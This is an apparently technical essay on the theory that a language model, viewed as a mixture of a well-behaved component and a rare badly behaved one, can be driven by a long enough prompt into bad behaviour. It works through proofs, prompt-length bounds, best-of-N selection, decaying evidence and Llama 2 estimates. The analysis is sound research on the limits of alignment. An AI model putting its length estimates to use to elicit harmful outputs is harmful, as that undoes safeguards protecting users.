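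In this formula, s is a whole text. It is as if the model tossed one biased coin before the first word and let the chosen component write everything. If it tossed a new coin for every sentence, P₋ would write the same share of sentences after any prompt. With a single toss, the text so far is evidence about how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule gives the prediction for the next sentence y:

P(y | s) = w(s) P₋(y | s) + (1 − w(s)) P₊(y | s)

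w(s) = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

Suppose P₋ has a weight α of 1%, and the prompt is a sentence with probability 0.2 under P₋ and 0.002 under P₊. The prompt multiplies the odds of P₋ by 100, from 1:99 to 100:99, which raises its weight from 1% to about 50%.

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the log of the ratio between the two weights. Each sentence adds its own log ratio to the total:

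log [w(s) / (1 − w(s))] = log [α / (1 − α)] + Σ log [P₋(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) / P₊(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁)]

The table below starts from a weight of e⁻²⁰, about one in 485 million, and assumes that every sentence of the prompt carries exactly 5 nats. P₊ has an expected behaviour score of 0.90 after any prompt, and P₋ has −0.80.

| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of P₋ | Weight of P₋ | Score of the whole model |
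|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0.0000002% | 0.90 |
| 1 | −15 | 0.00003% | 0.90 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.90 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | −0.79 |
| 6 | 10 | 99.995% | −0.80 |

Each added sentence raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the score hardly changes over the first three sentences and then falls sharply over the next two. Someone who watched only the score would have almost no warning of the drop.

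The same algebra describes ordinary learning from examples in a prompt, and Wolf and colleagues took their method from research on it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat a model as a mixture of tasks and prove that worked examples identify the right task. The probability of the prompt under any wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) splits the odds into a part from the instruction and the question, which stays within fixed limits, and a part from the examples, which keeps growing. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) proves that the average log ratio per example converges to the KL divergence between the two tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses log-odds to describe how models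 adopt personas, and gives later examples less weight.

### The conditions

Theorem 1 has three conditions:

1. The model is a mixture of P₋ and P₊ over whole texts, and α is greater than zero.
2. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ for some β above zero, so its expected KL from P₊ exceeds β nats per sentence at every prefix length.
3. After every possible prompt, the expected behaviour score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number no lower than −1.

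Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. Its length in sentences, rounded up, is

n = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The first condition is easy to meet on its own, since any distribution can be written as a mixture of others in countless ways. The other two restrict which mixtures count. The second lets evidence for P₋ accumulate without limit. This evidence need not concern the bad behaviour. If P₋ also has an unusual vocabulary, harmless sentences in that vocabulary raise its weight too.

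The third condition is very strong as written. It requires P₋ to behave badly on average after any prompt, including a polite one, a long technical document or a request for a translation. Wolf and colleagues need something like it because they choose the prompt for its log ratio, without checking what P₋ would write next. But the proof uses the condition only at that prompt, so it would be enough for P₋ to behave badly after its own typical texts.

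A model can have many decompositions that meet the conditions, and the theorem holds for each. A narrower component can therefore give a shorter prompt even though it is rarer. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the prompt is five sentences long. If one part of that component has a tenth of the weight but differs from the rest of the model by 8 nats per sentence, the prompt for that part is four sentences long.

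### From a likelihood ratio to a length

The proof combines three lemmas. Lemma 3 supplies the prompt. Let P₋ write n sentences, and take the log ratio of the text's probabilities under P₋ and P₊. By the chain rule, the average of this log ratio is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, and each of those exceeds β:

E[ log P₋(s)/P₊(s) ] > βn

At least one text must be at or above the average, so some text of n sentences has P₊(s)/P₋(s) < e^(−βn). This sum starts with an empty prefix, but the definition of β-distinguishability covers only prefixes of one sentence or more, so the condition must also hold for the opening sentence. If it doesn't, n + 1 sentences are enough to reach the same bound, because a KL divergence is never negative.

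The argument guarantees the complete prompt's total log ratio, but not how that total builds up from sentence to sentence. Wolf and colleagues write that the log ratio exceeds βk after the first k sentences, for every k in the prompt, but an average over complete texts can't establish this. Suppose β is 5, and P₋ opens with sentence A or sentence B, half the time each. A adds 9 nats to the log ratio and B adds 2, for an average of 5.5. The next sentence adds nothing after A and 12 nats after B, for an average of 6. Every later sentence adds 6 nats. The average total therefore exceeds 5 nats per sentence at every length, as the condition requires. But every text falls short at some point, because those that start with B have only 2 of the required 5 nats after one sentence, and those that start with A have only 9 of the required 10 after two. Theorem 1 still holds, because it depends only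 on the total for the complete prompt, but the first half of that prompt may add very little.

Lemma 1 shows that a high likelihood ratio brings the model's predictions close to those of P₋. Let r be the odds against P₋ after the prompt:

r = [(1 − α)/α] × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

Write P(y | s) as a fraction, with the mixture's probability for the prompt and y together on top and its probability for the prompt alone underneath. Dropping the P₊ term from the top gives a lower limit of P₋(y | s)/(1 + r), which is at least (1 − r) P₋(y | s). Dropping it from the bottom instead gives an upper limit of P₋(y | s) + r P₊(y | s). Together these give

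| P(y | s)/P₋(y | s) − 1 | ≤ r × max{ P₊(y | s)/P₋(y | s), 1 }

Lemma 2 turns this into a statement about behaviour. The two expected scores differ by at most twice the total variation distance, and that equals the sum of |P(y | s) − P₋(y | s)| over all sentences y. By Lemma 1 that sum is at most r times the sum of the larger of P₊(y | s) and P₋(y | s), which is at most 2. Writing B(P | s) for the expected score of P after the prompt s,

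| B(P | s) − B(P₋ | s) | ≤ 2r

The same result can be derived more directly. The model's score is a weighted average of the two components' scores, so it differs from P₋'s score by 1 − w(s) times the gap between the components' scores. That gap is at most 2, and 1 − w(s) is at most r.

To finish the proof, we choose n large enough that P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4. Then r is below ε/4, and the model's score is within ε/2 of the score of P₋, which is at most γ. This is twice as close as the theorem requires, so log 2 could replace log 4. That would save only 0.69 nats, which is usually a small part of a sentence.

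With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the prompt needs 20 + 2.30 + 1.39 = 23.7 nats. Dividing by 5 gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If P₋ has an expected score of at most −0.8, the whole model's score is then below −0.7. These values are realistic, since Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama models suggest 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 nats per sentence for β. The length responds very differently to the three quantities:

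| log(1/α) | β | ε | Nats needed | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 23.7 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 | 26.0 | 6 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 23.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 23.7 | 24 |

Raising log(1/α) from 20 to 40 makes the component 485 million times rarer but less than doubles the prompt length guaranteed to bring out the behaviour. Dividing β by five multiplies that length by about five. Training that makes a behaviour rarer but also more distinctive could therefore shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that training from human feedback does this.

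The theorem requires less of the components than the earlier work did. Wies and colleagues assume that successive examples are nearly independent and that every token has a probability above some constant c. Their central lemma also requires a KL divergence between components of more than 8 log(1/c). With a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, c must be below 1/151,643, so the divergence must exceed 95 nats. Wolf and colleagues need neither assumption and allow any positive β, but Theorem 1 guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists, whereas the result of Wies and colleagues holds for most random sets of examples.

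### Prompts sampled from the component

Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to most texts that P₋ would write. It adds a condition called σ-similarity, which limits how much the log ratio can vary: over n sentences, its variance must be less than nσ². If the prompt is a sample from P₋ with a length of more than

max { (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), 4σ²/(β²δ) }

sentences, the model's expected score is below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

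The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance that a random quantity falls far below its average. The average log ratio exceeds βn, so with probability at least 1 − δ the log ratio exceeds βn − σ√(n/δ). Once n passes 4σ²/(β²δ), the subtracted term is less than half of βn, so the log ratio is at least β/2 nats per sentence. The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 1, with half the evidence per sentence.

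This halving is convenient but wasteful. Solving Cantelli's inequality for n directly gives shorter prompts. If the log ratio has roughly a normal distribution, as a sum of many similar terms often does, they are shorter still. With σ = 3 and the other values as before (log(1/α) = 20, β = 5, ε = 0.1), the lengths are:

| Chance of failure, δ | Theorem 5 | Cantelli solved directly | Normal distribution |
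|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| 1% | 145 | 45 | 9 |

The figures that assume a normal distribution are probably the most realistic for moderate δ, but they are not guaranteed and would be wrong if the log ratio were occasionally very low. If even a few failures matter, measuring the distribution of the log ratio is better than relying on its variance.

If text is sampled from P₋, the probability that the ratio P(s)/P₋(s) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) use this result, which needs no assumption about variance, in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*. The weight of P₋ is α divided by this ratio, so the chance that text sampled from P₋ ever reduces that weight to a tenth of α is at most 10%, however long the text is.

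### The best of several answers

A developer can also sample several answers, score them with a program and show only the best. Theorem 4 states that this makes the required prompt longer by only log N/β sentences, where N is the number of answers:

n = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 + log N) / β

In the proof, a bad answer gets through only if all N answers come from P₋, which happens with probability w(s)^N. The chance that at least one answer comes from P₊ is 1 − w(s)^N, which is at most N(1 − w(s)). To keep that chance equally small, the odds against P₋ must be N times smaller, which takes log N more nats. With the running values, generating 100 answers raises the required prompt length from five sentences to six, and generating 1,000 raises it to seven, for a thousand times as much computation as a single answer.

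The proof has a gap, however, because it treats the best of N sentences from P₋ as an ordinary sentence from P₋. Suppose P₋ produces sentences that score −1 nine times out of ten and +1 otherwise, whatever the prompt. Its average is −0.8, so it can meet the conditions. But the best of 100 such sentences scores +1 in 99.997% of cases, so a longer prompt from P₋ does not bring the average score of the selected answers near −0.8. The theorem holds if every sentence P₋ can produce scores at most γ, rather than only the average. It is also nearly true if good sentences from P₋ are much rarer than one in N.

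How far selection can move a model in general is the subject of *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024). Many papers had given the KL divergence of the selected answers from the original ones as exactly

log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives only an upper limit. If the model has just two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing as N increases. When selecting from 100 sampled answers, the limit is 3.6 nats, a little less than the log N of 4.6 in Theorem 4. Their formula for the selected answer's probability also implies that selection can make any answer at most N times as likely. The log N in Theorem 4 comes from applying this worst-case factor to the answers from P₊.

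### A minimum length

Theorem 1 gives a length that is enough, but a shorter prompt may also work. A single sentence with a log ratio of 25 nats would do the job of five ordinary ones. Wolf and colleagues give no minimum, but one follows from the log-odds formula under an extra assumption. Suppose no sentence, after any prefix, can raise the log-odds of P₋ by more than M nats. After n sentences the log-odds are at most log[α/(1 − α)] + nM, so reaching even odds takes at least

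n ≥ log[(1 − α)/α] / M ≈ (log 1/α) / M

M can't be smaller than β, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and M = 8, reaching even odds takes at least three sentences, and Theorem 1 guarantees that five are enough to come within 0.1 of γ. These two bounds get closer together as M gets closer to β.

The minimum applies to the weight of P₋ and not directly to the model's behaviour, because a prompt could also make P₊ behave badly. A limit on behaviour also requires P₊ to behave well after every prompt, which is the mirror image of the theorem's third condition. If P₊ always has an expected score of at least 0.9, then after two sentences of at most 8 nats each, the weight of P₋ is at most 1.8% and the model's score is at least 0.87.

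Finding a valid M is difficult because it has to cover sentences that nobody has tried. Wies and colleagues assume that every token has a probability above c, which does provide a valid M. Each token's log ratio is then below log(1/c), so a sentence of T tokens can add at most T log(1/c) nats. But with 151,643 tokens in the vocabulary, log(1/c) is more than 11.9, so the minimum for log(1/α) = 20 is never more than two tokens, which is too low to be useful.

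Another necessary condition does not depend on M. Since P₋(s) is at most 1, a prompt can raise the log-odds by no more than its surprisal under P₊. A prompt can therefore reach even odds only if its probability under P₊ is at most about α. Like the surprisal ceiling on any prompt, this condition excludes only short or very common text.

### The log(1/α) budget

The evidence for P₋ over P₊ can grow for ever, but the KL divergence of P₋ from the whole model is at most log(1/α), however long the text. By the chain rule, this limit is a budget that all the steps share:

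Σ E[ KL( P₋(· | s₁…sₙ) ‖ P(· | s₁…sₙ) ) ] ≤ log 1/α, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum covers every prefix length, with no upper limit. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives this bound for any weighted sum of distributions, and Ray Solomonoff published an early version in 1978. The bound is useful in that field because it means that a predictor that mixes many hypotheses soon predicts almost as well as the true distribution. In a language model, the same convergence brings out the rare behaviour.

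The weights show where the budget goes. Hutter writes the change in a component's weight after each new piece of text y as

w(sy) = w(s) × P₋(y | s) / P(y | s)

The log ratio of P₋ to the whole model therefore equals the rise in the log of the weight on P₋. That log starts at log α and cannot exceed zero, so its total rise is at most log(1/α). In the example with 5 nats per sentence and log(1/α) = 20, the divergences of P₋ from the model over the first six sentences are 5.00, 5.00, 4.99, 4.31, 0.69 and 0.01 nats, which add up to almost exactly 20. Each sentence still provides the full 5 nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊.

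A model therefore cannot stay distinguishable from its own component, so the theorem's second condition compares P₋ with P₊ instead. With this budget, the expected divergence can exceed 0.1 nats at fewer than 200 prefix lengths, which need not be the shortest ones.

The budget limits an average over texts, so the sum of the divergences at a single text's prefixes can exceed it. For a budget of 20 nats, Markov's inequality limits this sum to 2,000 nats in 99% of texts. A theorem by Lattimore and colleagues lowers that limit to 440 nats. For 90% of texts, Markov's inequality gives a tighter limit than the theorem, 200 nats rather than 256.

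The same reasoning restricts how the mixture can be divided. Suppose P₊ contains a component R with weight v that produces almost the same texts as P₋, so the total KL divergence of P₋ from R never exceeds c nats at any length. Hutter shows that a nearby component is nearly as good as an exact one, which here limits the total KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ to log(1/v) + c. If v is one in a million and c is 6.2, the total never passes 20 nats, so P₋ can't be β-distinguishable from P₊ for any β. Moving R into the bad group solves this, since a component that produces almost the same texts as P₋ behaves almost as badly.

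## When each added sentence carries less evidence

Theorem 1 gives short prompts because it assumes that each sentence adds at least β nats of evidence for P₋ on average, however much text comes before it. In practice, later sentences may add less. A tenth rude sentence is weaker evidence for P₋ than the first if P₊ also makes rudeness more likely after nine rude sentences. If the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, some prompt still brings out the rare behaviour, but it may have to be hundreds or even billions of sentences long. If it shrinks fast enough, the theorem may not guarantee that any such prompt exists.

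### The relaxed condition

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues replace the constant β with a limit that falls as a power of the prompt's length:

KL( P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s) ) > β / |s|^η, for every prefix s, with 0 ≤ η < 1

Here |s| is the number of sentences in the prefix, and η is the decay exponent. The limit is constant if η = 0, and if η = 0.5 it halves each time the prefix quadruples in length.

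This condition must hold after every prefix, whereas the original only has to hold on average over prefixes sampled from P₋. A single prefix after which both components produce the same next sentence, such as the first half of a proverb, violates it. Theorem 1 needs only the average condition, because its proof adds up averages. After any prefix, at least one possible next sentence has a log ratio at least as large as the KL divergence there. Under the stricter condition, a user could therefore build the prompt one sentence at a time and stay above the guaranteed total throughout. The average condition doesn't guarantee this.

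The formula sets no limit for the first sentence, because |s| is zero. The calculations below assume the n-th sentence carries β/n^η nats, so a strict guarantee may need one extra sentence.

### Adding up the evidence

After n sentences, the guaranteed evidence is

β (1 + 1/2^η + 1/3^η + … + 1/n^η) ≈ β n^(1−η) / (1 − η)

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve β/x^η from 0 to n, which is βn^(1−η)/(1 − η). Wolf and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1 − η) and give the total as βn^(1−η). Their expression is a lower bound, because each of the n terms is at least β/n^η, and it grows at the same rate as the sum. But for long prompts it is too low by a factor of about 2 at η = 0.5 and 5 at η = 0.8.

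A modest error in the evidence becomes a large error in the length. Suppose β is 1 and the prompt needs 23.7 nats, as in the earlier example with log(1/α) = 20 and ε = 0.1. At η = 0.8, the formula without the factor gives 7.5 million sentences, while the exact sum reaches 23.7 nats after about 5,600. The formula with the factor gives only 2,400, because the area exceeds the sum by about 4.4 nats. The approximation is good for seeing how the length grows, but the exact sum is better for calculating it. These are the lengths from the exact sums, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1:

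| η | Sentences if log(1/α) = 20 (23.7 nats) | Sentences if log(1/α) = 40 (43.7 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 158 | 510 |
| 0.8 | about 5,600 | about 83,000 |
| 1 | about 11 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At η = 1.5, the guaranteed total never passes 2.6 nats, however long the prompt.

### How the length grows with rarity

Let E be the evidence the prompt needs, log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4. For η below 1, solving the approximate formula for n gives

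n ≈ [ (1 − η) E / β ]^(1/(1−η))

The prompt's length grows polynomially in log(1/α), roughly as the square at η = 0.5 and as the fifth power at η = 0.8. A small α still offers limited protection, since raising log(1/α) from 20 to 40 makes the prompt only about three times as long at η = 0.5.

At η = 1, the sum is the harmonic series, which grows like log n + 0.58. The required prompt length is then roughly 0.56 e^(E/β), which is exponential in log(1/α). With β = 1, a component 485 million times rarer requires a prompt 485 million times as long. Wolf and colleagues restrict η to values below 1, but their argument also works at η = 1 because the harmonic series grows without limit.

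When the decay exponent η is above 1, the sum converges, so the guaranteed evidence has a finite total, equal to 2.61β at η = 1.5. This total is enough if β is large. With β = 10, it is 26.1 nats, and the prompt reaches the required 23.7 nats in fewer than 70 sentences. With these values, the guarantee fails only for components rarer than about one in 5.5 billion. A larger β also helps at η = 1, where β = 5 cuts the length from 11 billion sentences to 64. The decay exponent is therefore of little use for estimating prompt length unless β is also known.

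### Losing the guarantee does not protect the model

β/n^η is only a lower limit on the evidence, so a finite total at η = 1.5 doesn't show that the model is safe. If the limits add up to 2.6 nats, some prompt provides at least about that much evidence, and others may provide far more.

Capping the total evidence a prompt can add requires an upper limit on the evidence in each sentence, like the M that gave the minimum prompt length. Suppose that this limit shrinks too, so that the n-th sentence can add at most M/n^η nats. With M = 5 and η = 1.5, a prompt of any length adds at most 13.1 nats. If log(1/α) is 20, the log-odds never rise above −6.9, so the weight of P₋ never exceeds 0.1%. The model then behaves well after every prompt, as long as P₊ does.

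A prompt can carry unlimited evidence even when the average evidence has an upper limit. Suppose P₋ writes a certain catchphrase as its n-th sentence with probability 1/n^1.5, P₊ writes it 22,000 times less often, and the two components otherwise write the same things. The n-th sentence then carries at most 10/n^1.5 nats on average, which adds up to at most about 26 nats over an endless text. But a user can type the catchphrase repeatedly, adding 10 nats each time.

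### Why the evidence might shrink

When examples are drawn independently from the same task, later ones carry as much evidence on average as earlier ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 17, using prompts whose examples follow addition, with subtraction and multiplication as the alternatives. Some examples fit more than one operation. For instance, 2 and 0 give 2 under both addition and subtraction. The experiment varied how often the examples identified the right operation, and sampled 2,000 prompts at each of seven lengths from 1 to 64 examples. The evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples, which is the case η = 0, and was exactly zero when no example was informative.

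*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) also assumes linear growth, but multiplies the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 makes every example count half as much. That lowers β and leaves η at zero, so the coefficient can't describe a case where each added example carries less evidence as the prompt grows.

Each added sentence can carry less evidence if the rival component adapts to the text. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) studies how language learners work out that a phrase they never hear is ungrammatical. Here, P₋ is "the phrase is forbidden" and P₊ is "the phrase is allowed". If speakers are known to use an allowed phrase on half of all occasions, each occasion without it adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence for P₋, and 35 such occasions provide 23.7 nats.

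If the rate of use is unknown and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, each silence is also evidence that the phrase is allowed but rare, so P₊ becomes better at predicting silence. After n silences the total evidence is log(n + 1) nats, and the n-th silence adds about 1/n, which is the borderline case η = 1. The number of silences needed to reach 23.7 nats rises from 35 to about 20 billion.

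Zhao also proves that the same number of silences gives at least as much evidence when spread over several contexts, each with its own rate of use. If every silence came from a new context with an independently drawn rate, 35 would again be enough. This suggests that a varied prompt may carry more evidence than a repetitive one, although the proof is about silences, not prompts. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a related explanation for models that learn an invented network from a random walk through it. Successive steps are correlated, so each new step partly repeats what earlier steps showed.

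Measurements on ordinary text partly support a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) fits a power law to how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, but only for short contexts. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports that the measured fall is very slow and follows no known elementary formula. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), the gain per token from extending the context past a distance d falls roughly as 1/d.

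None of these studies measures η, because they test how well context predicts ordinary text, not how well it separates two components. A power law is probably a reasonable approximation over a limited range, but extrapolating it is risky. With β = 1, raising η from 0.8 to 1 increases the number of sentences needed from 5,600 to 11 billion.

### The same law from a falling loss

Research on how models learn from examples reaches the same formula from another direction. A model's loss on an example is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The starting assumption is that the loss on the n-th example falls towards a floor as a power law:

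L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^η

Adding up the part above the floor over N examples gives about A N^(1−η)/(1 − η), by the same approximation as before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* turns this into a formula for evidence in three steps:

1. An ideal reasoner would gain the same evidence from every example that fits the behaviour, so its total would be proportional to N.
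2. Dividing the summed loss by N gives a discount factor, [A/(1 − η)] N^(−η).
3. Multiplying the ideal total by this discount gives a log ratio of γN^(1−η), with γ = A/(1 − η).

The constant γ, called the rate here, already includes the factor that Wolf and colleagues leave out. Multiplying γ by 1 − η gives the value to compare with β, so a γ of 10 at η = 0.8 corresponds to a β of 2.

The derivation comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where N counts training updates instead of examples in a prompt. They study small networks that first learn a general method and may later switch to memorising the tasks in their training data. In their account, the network is initially biased towards the simpler method, and evidence for memorising builds up during training. The discount accounts for the network learning less from each update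 than an ideal reasoner would.

The power law can't hold forever in a model that is exactly a mixture of two components. For text written by P₋, the loss above the floor is the KL divergence of P₋ from the whole model, which can total at most log(1/α) over all examples. The sum of a power law with η at or below 1 grows without limit. With A = 1, η = 0.5 and log(1/α) = 20, it would exceed the maximum after 114 examples. The law could still describe a model with many components, or one that updates imperfectly, but the derivation doesn't show that a given model follows it. The formula's fit to real models is better evidence for the law.

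The formula also doesn't determine which examples matter most. When every example supports the same behaviour, as in this derivation, the total is the same whether later examples count for less or all examples lose weight equally as the prompt grows. These two possibilities would give different predictions for a prompt whose second half contradicts its first.

### The crossover point

If b is the log-odds of the unwanted component before the prompt, the log-odds after N examples are b + γN^(1−η). When b is negative, they reach zero, where the two components have equal weight, at

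N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−η))

If b is −6 (a starting weight of about 0.25%) and the rate γ is 1, the crossover comes after 6 examples at η = 0, 13 at η = 0.3 and 36 at η = 0.5. Doubling b to −12 doubles the number of examples needed at η = 0, to 12, and quadruples it at η = 0.5, to 144.

The formula is meant for a γ fitted to the smooth curve. If β is measured one sentence at a time, the exact sum is safer for short prompts. For example, at η = 0.5, a γ of 1 corresponds to a β of 0.5, and the exact sum reaches 6 nats after 45 examples, while the formula gives 36.

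*Belief Dynamics* extends the formula to activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Over a moderate range, steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to the vector's size, so it acts like a change in b. Changing b from −6 to −3 would move the crossover at η = 0.5 from 36 examples to 9. Wurgaft and colleagues use the same kind of formula to predict when a network will switch to memorising. In their version, N* can approach infinity when the two methods give nearly identical predictions, because training then provides almost no evidence for either.

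A larger η also makes the change in behaviour more gradual. In the example with b = −6, the weight of the unwanted component rises from 12% to 88% as the log-odds go from −2 to +2. This takes 4 examples at η = 0 (from the fourth to the eighth) and 48 at η = 0.5 (from the 16th to the 64th). The slower rise gives someone monitoring the model's answers more time to notice the change.

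## Fitting the bounds to real models

To calculate from Theorem 1 how many sentences a prompt needs for a particular model, we need the model's log(1/α) and β. We also need σ if the prompt is sampled from the unwanted component, and η if the evidence fades. We can't read these values directly from a model, because its components, if it has any, aren't labelled. Instead, researchers have trained a second model to stand in for the component, or shown a model increasing numbers of examples of a behaviour and fitted a curve to its answers.

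### A fine-tuned stand-in for the component

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues estimated α, β and σ for Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback. They fine-tuned a copy on 450 statements that expressed one undesired trait and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The chat model itself served as P₊ because it already behaved well.

To estimate β, they generated 10 sequences with the stand-in. At various lengths, they sampled 64 eight-token continuations from the stand-in and averaged the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. For σ², they tracked the variance of the log ratio over 30 sequences. In a separate convergence experiment, they measured how the stand-in's divergence from the chat model fell as the prompt grew, taking the divergence without a prompt as log(1/α) and the slope of the fall as β.

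| Quantity | Estimate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| β, agreeableness | about 20 nats per sentence | steady divergence |
| Upper limit on the same divergence | about 30 nats per sentence | steady divergence |
| σ², agreeableness | about 50 | steady divergence |
| log(1/α), two behaviours | 18 to 30 nats | convergence |
| log(1/α)/β, agreeableness | about 3 sentences | convergence |
| β, pretrained Llama 2 13B | 1 to 2 nats per sentence | convergence |

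For the other behaviour, opposition to immigration, β was about half as large. With β = 20 and σ² = 50, Theorem 5 requires five sentences for a 90% chance of success and 50 for a 99% chance, because the variance term dominates. This term is uncertain because a variance estimated from 30 sequences has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, even if the log ratio is normally distributed.

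Wolf and colleagues then checked the chat model's behaviour. They took 10 prompts written by the stand-in, sampled 32 replies after each sentence and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. Their theory limits the share of good replies after n sentences to

1 / (1 + e^(βn − log 1/α))

This limit reaches one half at n = log(1/α)/β sentences. With log(1/α) = 24 and β = 8, that is three sentences, and the limit falls from 99.97% after two sentences to 0.03% after four. The chat model gave only good replies after one sentence, and its behaviour changed at roughly the predicted length.

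The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted three sentences is the length at which the fitted divergence reaches zero. By then the chat model writes much like the stand-in, so we would expect it to share the stand-in's behaviour. A stricter test would estimate α and β from very short prompts and use them to predict behaviour after longer ones.

The pretrained version of the model, which had not been trained on human feedback, gave bad replies after a single sentence. In the convergence experiment, its β was about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues took this as a hint that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive.

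The method alone could produce such a gap, because the divergence can't fall by more than its starting value. If a model starts 5 nats from its stand-in, the slope can't exceed 5 nats per sentence, even if each sentence carries 20 nats of evidence. A larger α therefore lowers the fitted β. The two versions also had differently formatted prompts, and formatting mattered a great deal for the chat model.

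### One model in two roles

The chat model resisted the prompt in the steady-divergence experiment but not in the convergence experiment, and an appendix attributes the difference to the separators between statements. Wolf and colleagues trained both stand-ins on the same statements, joined in groups of three. They separated the statements with a full stop and a line break in the steady-divergence experiment, and with the markers that the chat format puts around a user's turn in the convergence experiment. They chose the plain separators so that the chat model would resist the prompt and could serve as P₊.

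Using the whole model as P₊ is reasonable for short prompts because, if the bad component is rare, the two are nearly identical until the prompt takes effect. But a model that contains P₋ must converge to it when a long enough prompt is sampled from P₋, and the chat model did not converge with plain separators. By the log(1/α) budget, a divergence that stays at 20 nats per sentence for ten sentences requires log(1/α) to be at least 200. The stand-in with plain separators is therefore either extremely rare within the chat model or not a component of it.

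A β of 20 from one stand-in also can't be combined with a log(1/α) of 18 to 30 from another. Together they would predict a crossover after 0.9 to 1.5 sentences, which matches neither experiment. The convergence experiment alone implies a β of roughly 5 to 10.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins are not true components. They argue that a stand-in should resemble the component if the model's training data included text like the fine-tuning statements. To check the fine-tuning, they trained pairs of earlier LLaMA models, one on good statements and one on bad, and classified each statement by which model found it more probable. For the ten behaviours they list, accuracy was 80% to 100% with 7 billion parameters and 95% to 100% with 30 billion. These results confirm that the two models in a pair differ in the intended way, but not that the original model contains either one as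 a component.

A more direct test uses the log ratio of a component's probability for a text to the whole model's. This log ratio can never exceed log(1/α), so the largest value in any sample is a lower bound on log(1/α). If that value keeps rising as the texts get longer, no fixed α works for every length. Researchers who estimate β already record the probabilities needed for this test.

Wolf and colleagues also looked for the mixture inside the network. In LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a simple classifier separated the internal representations of good and bad statements with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. They used this separation to derive a bad component for the next-token prediction. Each token's share of that component is proportional to eˣ − 1, where x is the bad part of the token's logit. The share is negative whenever x is negative, so the component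 is not generally a probability distribution. Theorem 1 requires a mixture over whole texts, so even a valid mixture for each token would not be enough.

### Why the straight line doesn't fit

Wolf and colleagues read log(1/α) off the starting value of the convergence curve, but it must be at least the sum of the divergences across sentences. If the divergence starts at 24 nats and falls by 8 with each sentence, the values are 24, 16, 8 and 0, which add up to 48. Any straight-line fall to zero over three sentences adds up to twice its starting value, so log(1/α) must be at least twice their estimate. In this example, doubling it makes the component 26 billion times rarer. If the statements are longer than the 8 tokens measured, the true total is larger still.

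Estimating α from the starting divergence relies on a lemma that this divergence equals log(1/α) if P₋ and P₊ never produce the same text. But if they never produced the same sentence, a single sentence would identify the component it came from, and the divergence would drop to zero immediately. When their sentences overlap, the starting divergence is only a lower bound on log(1/α).

The straight line in the theory, log(1/α) − βn, approximately limits the divergence over everything P₋ might write after n sentences, however long, but the experiment measured only the next few tokens. If each sentence adds the same amount of evidence, the divergence over the next sentence stays near β and then collapses, as in the earlier example with 5 nats per sentence.

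The three-sentence crossover is more reliable than the parameter estimates behind it. If log(1/α) is really 48 and the three sentences carry 24, 16 and 8 nats, the average evidence is 16 nats per sentence. Both values are double the estimates, but their ratio, which sets the crossover, is still 3. The crossover estimate is therefore usable for this model and this kind of prompt, but the separate estimates of α and β are unsafe to use in other formulas.

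### Fitting a curve to the answers

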